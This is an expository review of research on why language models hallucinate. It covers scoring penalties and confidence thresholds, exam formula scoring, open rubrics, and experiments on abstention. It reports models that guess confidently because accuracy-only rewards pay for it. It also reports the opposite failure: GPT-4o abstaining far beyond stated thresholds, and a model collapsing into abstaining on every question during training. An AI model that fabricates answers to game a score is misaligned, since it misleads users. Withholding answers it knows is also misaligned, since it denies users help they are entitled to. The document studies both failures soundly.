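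The most serious rival to the incentive account is poor self-knowledge. Even with the right incentives, a model can abstain in the right places only if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that current models do this too poorly to remove errors without also withholding many right answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.0. In the published results they reviewed, most scores on realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

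Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To bring errors down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 of 750 per 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The share became negligible only at an AUROC of around 0.95, well above that of any method they found for questions of this kind.

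If those figures are typical, having models abstain instead of guessing would deprive users of many right answers, which gives developers a reason to allow guessing apart from leaderboard scores. Any filter based on confidence involves the same kind of trade-off because of the memory limits that Guo and Li describe.

Language models have some usable information about their own errors, since an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 is well above chance. This counts against the view of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, that they understand their own output too superficially to fact-check it (InfoQ, 2025). The SimpleQA results also suggest that models have this information. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, and abstaining at random on half of them would have lowered its score by about 12 percentage points. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half and scored only 2 points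 lower than o4-mini. The two are different models, but they were about equally accurate in a later test that told them to guess, so GPT-5-thinking-mini probably did abstain mostly where it would have been wrong.

Commercial pressure might also keep abstention low. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, told *Science* that "fixing hallucinations would kill the product," according to Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. He argues that users want confident answers to any question and that checking for uncertainty takes more computing than guessing. According to Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, he estimated that OpenAI's proposal might make a chatbot say "I don't know" about a third of the time, and he expected users to leave as a result.

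A third seems too high for ordinary use, since people ask chatbots many questions that are easier than those in a hallucination test. OpenAI also released a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA, and the product didn't fail. But Xing is right that disappointing users would still be bad for business even with better benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues don't answer this objection in *Nature*. They do concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that abstains well when told the scoring rule may not do so in ordinary conversation.

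### Evidence that could separate the causes

The best test of how benchmark selection affects abstention would hold everything else fixed. Researchers could train several dozen candidates from one base model, select some by accuracy and others by net score, and repeat this for a few rounds. If the two groups ended up abstaining at very different rates, benchmark selection would be a strong cause of the difference. Kalai and colleagues report no such experiment.

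Shi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much training rewards contribute to guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of unanswerable word problems, and training with a binary reward raised that share by 22 percentage points. The earlier guessing may have come from pretraining or instruction tuning, and the developer may have chosen the tuning by accuracy scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much benchmarks contribute.

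The influence of raters would be easier to test. Fein and colleagues have already removed the bias against hedging from reward models. If language models trained with these corrected reward models abstained much more often while the benchmarks stayed the same, raters' preferences would explain a good part of the problem. This can't be assumed, though, because abstention rose during preference training in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

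To separate errors caused by bad incentives from those caused by poor self-knowledge, researchers would need to check how confident a model is in its wrong answers. Errors on answers it rates at 10% are guesses, and a different scoring rule could make abstaining the better strategy. Errors on answers it rates at 95% are much harder to prevent by changing the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues found that about 13% of Tülu 3 8B's answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong. A model that acted on a 95% rating would keep answering until the penalty for an error exceeded 19 times the reward for a correct answer.

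## Penalties for wrong answers, and what human exams show about them

The factor of 19 for a model that is 95% sure comes from a rule that works for any penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-L) = p - L(1-p)$$

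Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

This *t* is the confidence threshold. Solving the formula for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a 95% threshold requires a penalty of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ordinary accuracy, and the SAT since 2016 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | The SAT before 2016 |
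| 1 | 0.5 | Net score |
| 3 | 0.75 | Experiments by Kalai and colleagues |
| 4 | 0.8 | A classifier that pays 0.2 for each rejection (see below) |
| 9 | 0.9 | Experiments by Kalai and colleagues |

The penalty has to grow much faster than the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a penalty nine times as large, and a threshold of 0.99 requires a penalty of 99.

Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Chow (1970), who in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error, *c* for a rejection and 0 for a correct label, the system should give a label only if its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the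 threshold is 0.8.

The same paper points out that the system doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule, since the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. A language model can likewise abstain well at one threshold with fairly rough estimates of whether its answers are correct, as long as each estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold. Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it rejects. That is less useful here because it requires accurate probabilities, and post-trained models often give inaccurate ones.

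### Paying for abstention instead

Developers can get the same threshold without taking points away. They can give 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so that a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the equivalent penalty scores. With *t* = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after the subtraction, and 1, 0 and −3 after the division.

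Both versions rank models identically on the same set of questions, because the same formula converts every model's total from one version to the other. If abstaining earns half a point, Model A from the first section, with 40 right, 12 wrong and 48 abstentions, gets 40 + 24 = 64 points. Model B, with 44 right and 6 abstentions, gets 44 + 3 = 47. Subtracting 50 from each total and doubling the result gives their net scores, +28 and −6.

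The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a threshold of *t* = 0.75 as 2. The preprint's own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.

### Ten questions under three penalties

Suppose a model is given ten questions and accurately estimates its chances of answering them correctly as 98%, 95%, 92%, 85%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With no penalty for wrong answers, it should answer all ten. With a penalty of 1, it should answer the first six, and with a penalty of 9, only the first three.

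| Strategy | Expected right | Expected wrong | Total at *L* = 0 | Total at *L* = 1 | Total at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.95 | 1.90 | −30.50 |
| Answer the first six | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | −4.00 |
| Answer the first three | 2.85 | 0.15 | 2.85 | 2.70 | 1.50 |

Each strategy scores highest under only one penalty, although the model's knowledge is the same in every row. Answering all ten questions instead of six raises the score by less than a point when errors carry no penalty, but lowers it by more than 26 points when each error carries a penalty of 9.

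Misjudging its chance of being right can also lose a model more points under the harshest penalty. The fourth question has an 85% chance of success, so answering it at *L* = 9 loses half a point on average (0.85 − 9 × 0.15). If the model estimated its chance at 95%, it would calculate an expected gain of half a point and answer. So a bad score under a high penalty can come from inaccurate confidence estimates as much as from a willingness to guess.

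None of this determines which penalty to choose. Horokh and Rizzo note that the net score still rewards guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and the same error can matter far more in one setting than in another. A wrong birthday may be harmless in small talk but could do serious harm in a hospital, where staff use birthdays to check that a patient is getting the right treatment.

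### Formula scoring and the old SAT

Exam designers have mostly avoided the question of harm by choosing a penalty that cancels out luck. *Formula scoring*, the usual method for multiple-choice tests, takes the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong ones divided by the number of wrong options per question, a formula set out in *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*. With *k* options, each error therefore costs 1/(*k* − 1), and a blind guess has an expected score of

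$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1} = 0$$

The threshold is 1/*k*. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes a Dutch test for medical students with two to five options per question, where the penalty ranged from a full point for two options to a quarter point for five.

The SAT, the American university entrance exam, had five options per question and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, which set the threshold for answering at only 20%. Under this formula scoring, a blind guess neither gained nor lost points on average, and a student who could rule out one option and guessed blindly among the other four gained an average of a sixteenth of a point. The most likely of five options always has at least a 20% chance of being correct, so a student with accurate beliefs who wanted the highest average score never had a reason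 to leave a blank.

*The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014) also notes that the College Board, which runs the SAT, never used the name "guessing penalty". The marking scheme depends only on whether answers are right or wrong, so it penalizes wrong guesses and mistakes in reasoning alike. Any penalty on a language model's wrong answers likewise applies to both confident errors and guesses.

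In March 2014, the College Board announced that it would drop the penalty from the 2016 exam. Its president, David Coleman, said the test should offer "worthy challenges, not artificial obstacles", the Associated Press (2014) reported. According to Education Week (2014), the Board wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and have students give their best answer to every question without fear of losing marks. Inside Higher Ed said the old rule drew students into "strategy games" about when they had eliminated enough options to make a guess worthwhile. With no penalty and four options per question instead of five, the expected score from a blind guess rose from zero to a quarter of a point.

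Other exams still penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues name India's JEE, NEET and GATE, which control entry to engineering and medical courses, and say that the American AP and GRE exams used to have penalties. Spain's MIR, the exam doctors take to enter specialist training, also scores wrong answers and blanks differently.

### Who leaves questions blank

Human test-takers respond strongly to penalties for wrong answers, even penalties that shouldn't change their answers. In an experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014), everyone answered every question when wrong answers had no penalty. When wrong answers lost points, many people skipped questions, and those people scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

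Mathematical training doesn't seem to stop people from leaving questions unanswered when guessing would raise their expected score. *Shut Up And Guess*, a forum post, describes a test in the writer's postgraduate course that deducted half a point for a wrong answer. A blind guess was right half the time, so guessing gained a quarter of a point on average. Most of the class had science degrees, yet every classmate the writer talked to afterwards had marked "don't know" at least once.

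The usual explanation is risk aversion. A blank gives a certain zero, and some people prefer that to a gamble with the same or a slightly better average. Under formula scoring, according to VoxEU, a student who doesn't mind risk will answer whenever one option looks best, whereas a risk-averse student will answer only when fairly sure. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal (2005) proved that penalties for errors and credit for abstention are equivalent only for people who are neutral about risk, and their field experiment with real exams suggested that risk aversion accounts for the differences. Risk-averse people leave more blanks when errors lose points than when blanks earn them.

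Students have some knowledge about the questions they leave blank. *The progress test of medicine* reports that when Dutch medical students also had to mark the most likely option wherever they had chosen "?", meaning "I don't know", they got a higher share of the questions right with those forced choices included.

A larger study became possible when the Dutch schools replaced this test with an adaptive one that had no "?" option. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) followed 5,914 students who took both. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more blanks generally did better on the new one. For first-year students, each extra standard deviation of blanks went with an ability estimate 0.47 standard deviations higher. By the fifth year the difference was only 0.22, and older students may have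 learned to use the option better. Some fifth-year students showed the reverse pattern, and the researchers couldn't tell from the records why anyone had left a question blank.

### Differences between men and women

Women tend to skip more questions than men when a test deducts points for wrong answers. Baldiga found this gap between women and men who didn't differ in knowledge or confidence, and risk preferences explained less than half of it.

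*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) tested a milder rule on 9,906 papers from a maths contest for pupils aged about 10 to 17 in the Madrid region. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing. A blank earned nothing in the first 13 questions and 1 point in the last 12. In those last 12, answering raised a pupil's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, the same threshold as on the old SAT. Girls left more blanks than boys even in the first part, where a blank could never help, and the gap grew by 0.14 standard deviations in the second. Girls already trailed boys by about 51 places in a ranking of roughly 1,000, and the rule lowered them by about 10 more. High-ability girls accounted for most of the difference.

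Risk aversion explained most of the gap in this contest, but the measure of risk aversion was weak. The questionnaire asked pupils how sure they had been before answering when a blank was worth a point, which is close to asking how often they left blanks. Unsurprisingly, their replies predicted the blanks. Baldiga's lower figure seems more reliable.

It is less clear that penalties lower women's marks overall. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomized which questions carried penalties in an economics exam for more than 500 students in Spain. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. High-ability students gained from the penalties in that course, and more of those students were women. Many studies have found the gap in skipping, but it lowers women's marks only slightly in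 some and not at all in others, probably because the effect depends on who takes the test.

Letting people spread their answer over several options, according to how sure they are, might avoid much of the problem. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that used this format with money at stake, and in which women outscored men. A test that allows only one answer or a blank partly measures how willing people are to commit to an answer.

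### Penalties as a way to measure knowledge

Penalties for wrong answers make exam scores depend less on lucky guesses but more on people's attitude to risk. *The don’t know option in progress testing* describes this as a choice between random error and bias. Whether penalties make an exam more accurate depends on which kind of error its designers mind more.

In the simulations of *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, the best penalty for wrong answers was fairly high, because the disadvantage to risk-averse students was small compared with the measurement error from lucky guesses that the penalty prevented. But luck averages out on a long test. In *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, Direr looked for the marks that bring scores closest to true ability and found that the best marks make the weakest examinees leave blanks unless the test has a very large number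 of questions.

Many AI benchmarks, including SimpleQA, are that long, and blind guesses at open-ended questions rarely succeed anyway. Plain accuracy with every question answered is therefore a good measure of how much a model knows. The argument for penalties has to rest on the behavior that accuracy rewards rather than on how well it measures knowledge.

### From students to language models

The threshold rule applies to models unchanged because it is only arithmetic, but the size of the penalty does not carry over from exams. A birthday question has 365 possible answers, so formula scoring would deduct 1/364 of a point for a wrong date. That would cancel the average gain from a blind guess, but a model whose guess is even slightly better than chance would still score higher on average by answering, and nearly all its dates would be wrong. A penalty meant to protect users has to reflect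 the harm that errors do, and exam practice gives no guidance on how to measure that harm.

Exam designers treat willingness to guess as a source of bias, because two students who know the same amount should ideally get the same mark even if one guesses more. But people need to know how willing a chatbot is to guess, so a benchmark should give different scores to two models that know the same amount if one invents more dates.

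A model trained to maximize its average reward has no obvious counterpart to risk aversion, so deducting 3 points for an error should set the same threshold as awarding 0.75 points for an abstention. Training algorithms may still respond differently to the two, as they do to other changes in a reward. A model that reads about the penalty in a prompt is more like a student reading exam instructions, and the postgraduates who marked "don't know" show that even clever test-takers who know the rule may not follow it.

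The human studies provide little evidence about harsh penalties. Most used confidence thresholds at or near the chance that a blind guess is right, whereas under a penalty of 9 a model should withhold some answers that are probably right. Still, the Dutch students' blanks hid knowledge, much as the model simulated by Yona and colleagues had to withhold right answers.

People also learn about errors outside exams. Kalai and colleagues remark that someone who makes up friends' birthdays will soon be embarrassed. So a student whose exams reward guessing can still say "I don't know" in everyday life. A model has no such experience unless its developers build it into training.

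### When only first place counts

The threshold rule tells a test-taker how to get the highest expected score, but someone who cares only about winning should sometimes break it. Suppose errors cost 1 point and the leader has finished on 50. A challenger has 48 points and five questions left, each with a 40% chance of success. Answering all five would lose a point on average, so by the threshold rule the challenger should abstain, and would then certainly come second. But four or five right answers would lift the total to 51 or 53. The chance of that is

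$$5\,(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 8.7\%$$

A challenger who gets nothing for second place should take it.

Tripling the penalty hardly changes this. The challenger's best plan would then be to answer three questions and hope that all are right, which still wins 6.4% of the time. A larger penalty lowers the challenger's score further if any answer is wrong, but losing by ten points is no worse than losing by two if only first place counts. A leader has reason to be careful, and may do best to abstain even on questions where answering would raise the expected score.

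This can't quite happen under formula scoring, because the best option never has a negative expected score. It can happen under the heavier penalties proposed for language models, and developers do care about ranking first.

On a long benchmark, a trailing model can rarely catch the leader by lucky guessing. A lead of one percentage point on SimpleQA is about 43 points. With a penalty of 1 and guesses that succeed 40% of the time, the trailing model would have less than one chance in a million of catching up, however many questions it chose to guess on. Luck is more likely to change the ranking on short tests, when scores are very close, or when a developer can enter many versions and publish only the best. If twenty versions each had an independent 8.7% chance of overtaking the leader, the chance that at least one would do so would be 84%. If the leaderboard accepted only one entry per developer,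 that chance would fall back to 8.7%.

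## Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for errors in a benchmark suits both a crossword clue and a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into each question, so that the model has this information before it answers or abstains. They call the rubric open when the question includes the scoring and closed when it doesn't.

Kalai and colleagues would add a short statement of the scoring rule to the benchmarks that developers already use, without changing the questions or answer keys. For a penalty of 1, the statement would be that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, it would be that only fully correct answers earn credit, "so make your best guess if unsure".

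### One behaviour for every penalty

If the penalty is hidden, a model has to give the same answers whatever the penalty is. In the earlier example, a model faces ten questions, with chances of success from 98% down to 5%. If it answers the six it is most likely to get right, it gets the best possible score at a penalty of 1. But it falls 0.95 points short of the best score when errors carry no penalty, and 5.5 points short at a penalty of 9. A bolder model would beat it when there is no penalty, and a more cautious one would beat it at a penalty of 9, so developers with different users in mind would not agree on which model is best.

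If the question states the penalty, the same model can get the best score at every penalty, whether that means answering all ten questions, six or three. To do so, it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold that the penalty implies. The choice of penalties then matters less, and they could even be random, as long as each question states them.

Researchers call a model that follows this rule behaviourally calibrated. Unlike ordinary calibration, behavioural calibration depends on when the model answers. Testers can check it without asking for probabilities, by stating several thresholds and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is right at each one.

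### The four-model case study

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would change which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026, they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then added a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". This should catch many invented facts, such as the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

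For the open rubrics, the researchers told the model how much credit an abstention would earn, which they found simpler to understand than a penalty. (A small check with penalties suggested similar results.) The table gives the average score per question, first without the method and then with it:

| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
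|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, but it raises all their scores when the question states the scoring rule. A developer who used such open rubrics would therefore have a reason to adopt the method.

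Stating the penalty also helped without the two-answer method. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty helped about as much as using the method alone.

But the models didn't adjust enough at higher penalties. They abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A score below zero at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the model's answers were right, even though the question included an instruction to abstain below 90% confidence.

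Kalai and colleagues also used an open rubric to compare GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, which is more accurate when the question doesn't state the scoring. When the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer roughly 62 more questions in every 100, but it got only about six more right.

### A different method when errors are free

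The case study claims that its method helps at every penalty, including zero, but the method works differently at zero. There, the question includes an instruction never to abstain, so when the two answers disagree, the model picks the better one instead of saying "I don't know." The gains of one or two points in the accuracy column therefore come from the second attempt rather than from abstaining.

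This is reasonable, because a system that can read the scoring rule can abstain when errors are heavily penalized and make its best guess when they carry no penalty. With a closed rubric, it can't tell which is wanted. But the result doesn't show that one technique for reducing hallucinations is best in every case. A developer would have to build a system that switches between two techniques.

Much of the improvement also comes from the penalty itself. At a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so a benchmark with a hidden penalty would favour the method too. But stating the scoring means the same system can also do well on an accuracy test, which removes the main reason for a developer to reject it.

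The experiment shows which system would score higher but doesn't test how developers would respond. They could ignore the new benchmark versions, as they have ignored many hallucination tests, or keep advertising the old accuracy figures. Benchmark maintainers would also have to agree on the wording and run each test at several penalties. The four-model experiment cost $2,778.56, mostly for models reasoning at length about the questions.

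### Conversations without a stated threshold

A model could do well on open rubrics by learning to abstain only when the question mentions a threshold, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one.

Developers could partly close this gap by putting the threshold in the system prompt. A hospital could tell its assistant to answer questions about patients only when it is at least 95% sure, and the maker of a quiz app could tell its assistant to guess. But a general chatbot has to infer the stakes from the conversation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics could test this ability if each question had a penalty suited to its context, though they note that the harms are hard to assess.

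Even a clearly stated threshold is only an incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The model also has to compare that estimate with the threshold and act on the result, and several experiments suggest that models often fail at this step.

### Models that can do the sums but don't use them

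Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how many points they would win or lose on multiple-choice questions. At the harshest setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and abstaining earned nothing, so a model should have answered only when it was at least 89% sure. The table gives the six models' average scores at this setting on medical licensing questions (MedQA), general exam questions (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

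| | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the scoring | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Told the scoring | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Told to work in steps, in one request | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| One request for each step | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Telling the models the scoring rule helped a little, but they still lost far more points than if they had always abstained. Wu and colleagues also tried a rule under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never raise their score, yet the models abstained on only 6–42% of the GPQA questions.

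When Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a pure gamble on one of four boxes, under the same rule, the models declined 93–99% of the time. They could do the arithmetic to see that a bet was bad when that was the whole task, but mostly didn't when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

Splitting the task into separate requests helped the most. The model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to give the answer. This way, the models explicitly calculated the expected score far more often. Asking for the same steps in a single request brought no consistent gain. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, showed the same pattern on GPQA. R1 scored −1.41 when told the scoring rule and −0.23 with separate requests.

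The separate requests lowered the models' average on GPQA from 0.41 to 0.36 when the penalty for errors was small. A right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so even a blind guess among four options would gain points on average, but the models still sometimes abstained.

The six models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with stated penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is about 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, where most of these models get most questions wrong, the penalty had almost no effect on how often they abstained. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

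Wang and colleagues then asked each model how confident it was in its answer, and withheld the answer themselves if its stated confidence was below the threshold. This improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

That conclusion seems too generous for this exam. All ten models still scored below zero at high penalties, so they would have done better by always abstaining. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91%, typically more than 80 points above its accuracy. On questions this hard, any rule that withholds more answers will raise the score, whether or not it singles out the wrong ones.

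The frontier models in the *Nature* case study responded more to stated thresholds than the models that Wang and colleagues tested. The questions may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA asks for single facts, while Humanity's Last Exam often requires a long solution, and a model may be less likely to discard its answer after working through one. Many of the models that Wang and colleagues tested were also small, cheap versions such as GPT-5-nano.

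### Evidence that confidence affects abstention

Models do make some use of their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). They measured each model's confidence when it had to choose an option, then asked the same questions with abstention allowed. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

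They also changed a model's confidence directly. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of internal activity that differed between confident and unconfident answers, and strengthened or weakened it while the model ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence, so confidence helps cause abstention in this model.

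But using confidence isn't the same as using it well. When GPT-4o had to choose an option, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them, and 69.1% of the answers it still gave were right. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 63.7%, so GPT-4o gave up more than half the questions for a gain of some five points. Its measured confidence could have done much better, because a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time. (Some wrong options were easy to rule out. One question asked who had won an engineering award, and "Golden Gate" was among the options.)

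Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, and in GPT-4o the threshold affected abstention about as much as confidence did. But GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The best guess among four options always clears that threshold, so a model following the instruction would have answered every question.

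The results also depended on the wording. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This was reasonable for studying how abstention works, but it overstates how well Gemma would follow an ordinary instruction.

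### Naming abstention and changing the threshold

A model may abstain more under an open rubric because the text mentions abstaining, not because it has compared its confidence with the threshold. Moon tested this with the wording from the *Nature* case study. The main tests covered 12 versions of four small open models, among them Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, taken after different stages of post-training. Half of the tests added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained:

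| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| The same, with the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the added line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

The added line raised abstention at a threshold of 75% from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect. Without the line, the small models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. A tester who compared only "no rule" with "threshold 75%" would see more abstention and might wrongly conclude that the models were following the threshold.

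A model can follow the rule and still abstain at the same rate at every threshold. If it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on them at all three thresholds. The results mostly fit this explanation with the added line, but not without it, because the models then often abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. In one version, this happened on 40% of the questions. A model applying the rule consistently couldn't do this unless the stated threshold changed its confidence in its answer.

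To separate poor self-knowledge from failure to apply the rule, Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be correct. Each prompt included the model's own answer, its stated chance of being correct (70%, for example), and the threshold. The model had to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. So these small models would probably fail to follow a stated threshold even with perfect self-knowledge.

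Larger models may do better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, but the rate at which it abstained on its own answers still rose by only about three points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments described here included the strongest models of late 2026, so stronger models may not show all of these failures.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

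A separate program, instead of the model, can apply the threshold and withhold doubtful answers, as in Moros-Daval's method. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its own answer was true and using the probability it assigned to "True". These raw probabilities were so unreliable that, with a threshold of 75%, using them scored worse than always abstaining. Moon therefore adjusted them using answers already marked right or wrong.

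With the adjusted figures, the 12 versions answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. At the 50% threshold, the adjusted figures clearly did better than the prompt with the added line, under which the models answered only 7% of questions. At 75%, the two did not clearly differ.

The adjustment also has to fit the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program gave too many answers. At a threshold of 75%, it again did worse than always abstaining. A developer would need graded examples that resemble what users will ask, and these are hard to get for a general chatbot.

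The alternative is to train the model to follow the stated threshold. Moon fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on examples of answering or abstaining according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, so a user who only wanted a short reply would have removed nearly all the abstention that the training had added.

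## Training rewards that pay for abstention or for accurate confidence

Developers can change the reward in reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning a model on examples of abstaining, as Moon did. The model then learns from the results of its own answers. Some of the new rewards score abstaining higher than an error. Others reward the model for stating its confidence accurately and leave the choice between answering and abstaining until later.

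The simplest abstention reward is ternary, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule, a model should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The usual binary reward sets that threshold at zero, so it removes abstention.

### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Before any extra training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 38.7% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. On a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while abstaining earns zero. Abstaining therefore gives a higher average reward on most of the questions from the start.

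This is unreasonable when the model can still improve. Training with a binary reward raised its accuracy to 56.3%, according to *KARL*, a study from Tsinghua University, so practice at answering helps. A model that abstains on every question gets no such practice. With the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early in training while abstention rose sharply, and in the run with the smallest batches the model soon abstained on every question.

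The researchers traced this to GRPO, which reinforces responses with above-average rewards. Suppose seven of eight responses to a question are wrong, earning −1 each, and one is an abstention, earning 0. The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention is 0.875 above average and each wrong answer is 0.125 below it. Groups with only errors and abstentions were the most common kind that affected abstention, and all of them pushed the model towards abstaining. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model stops learning.

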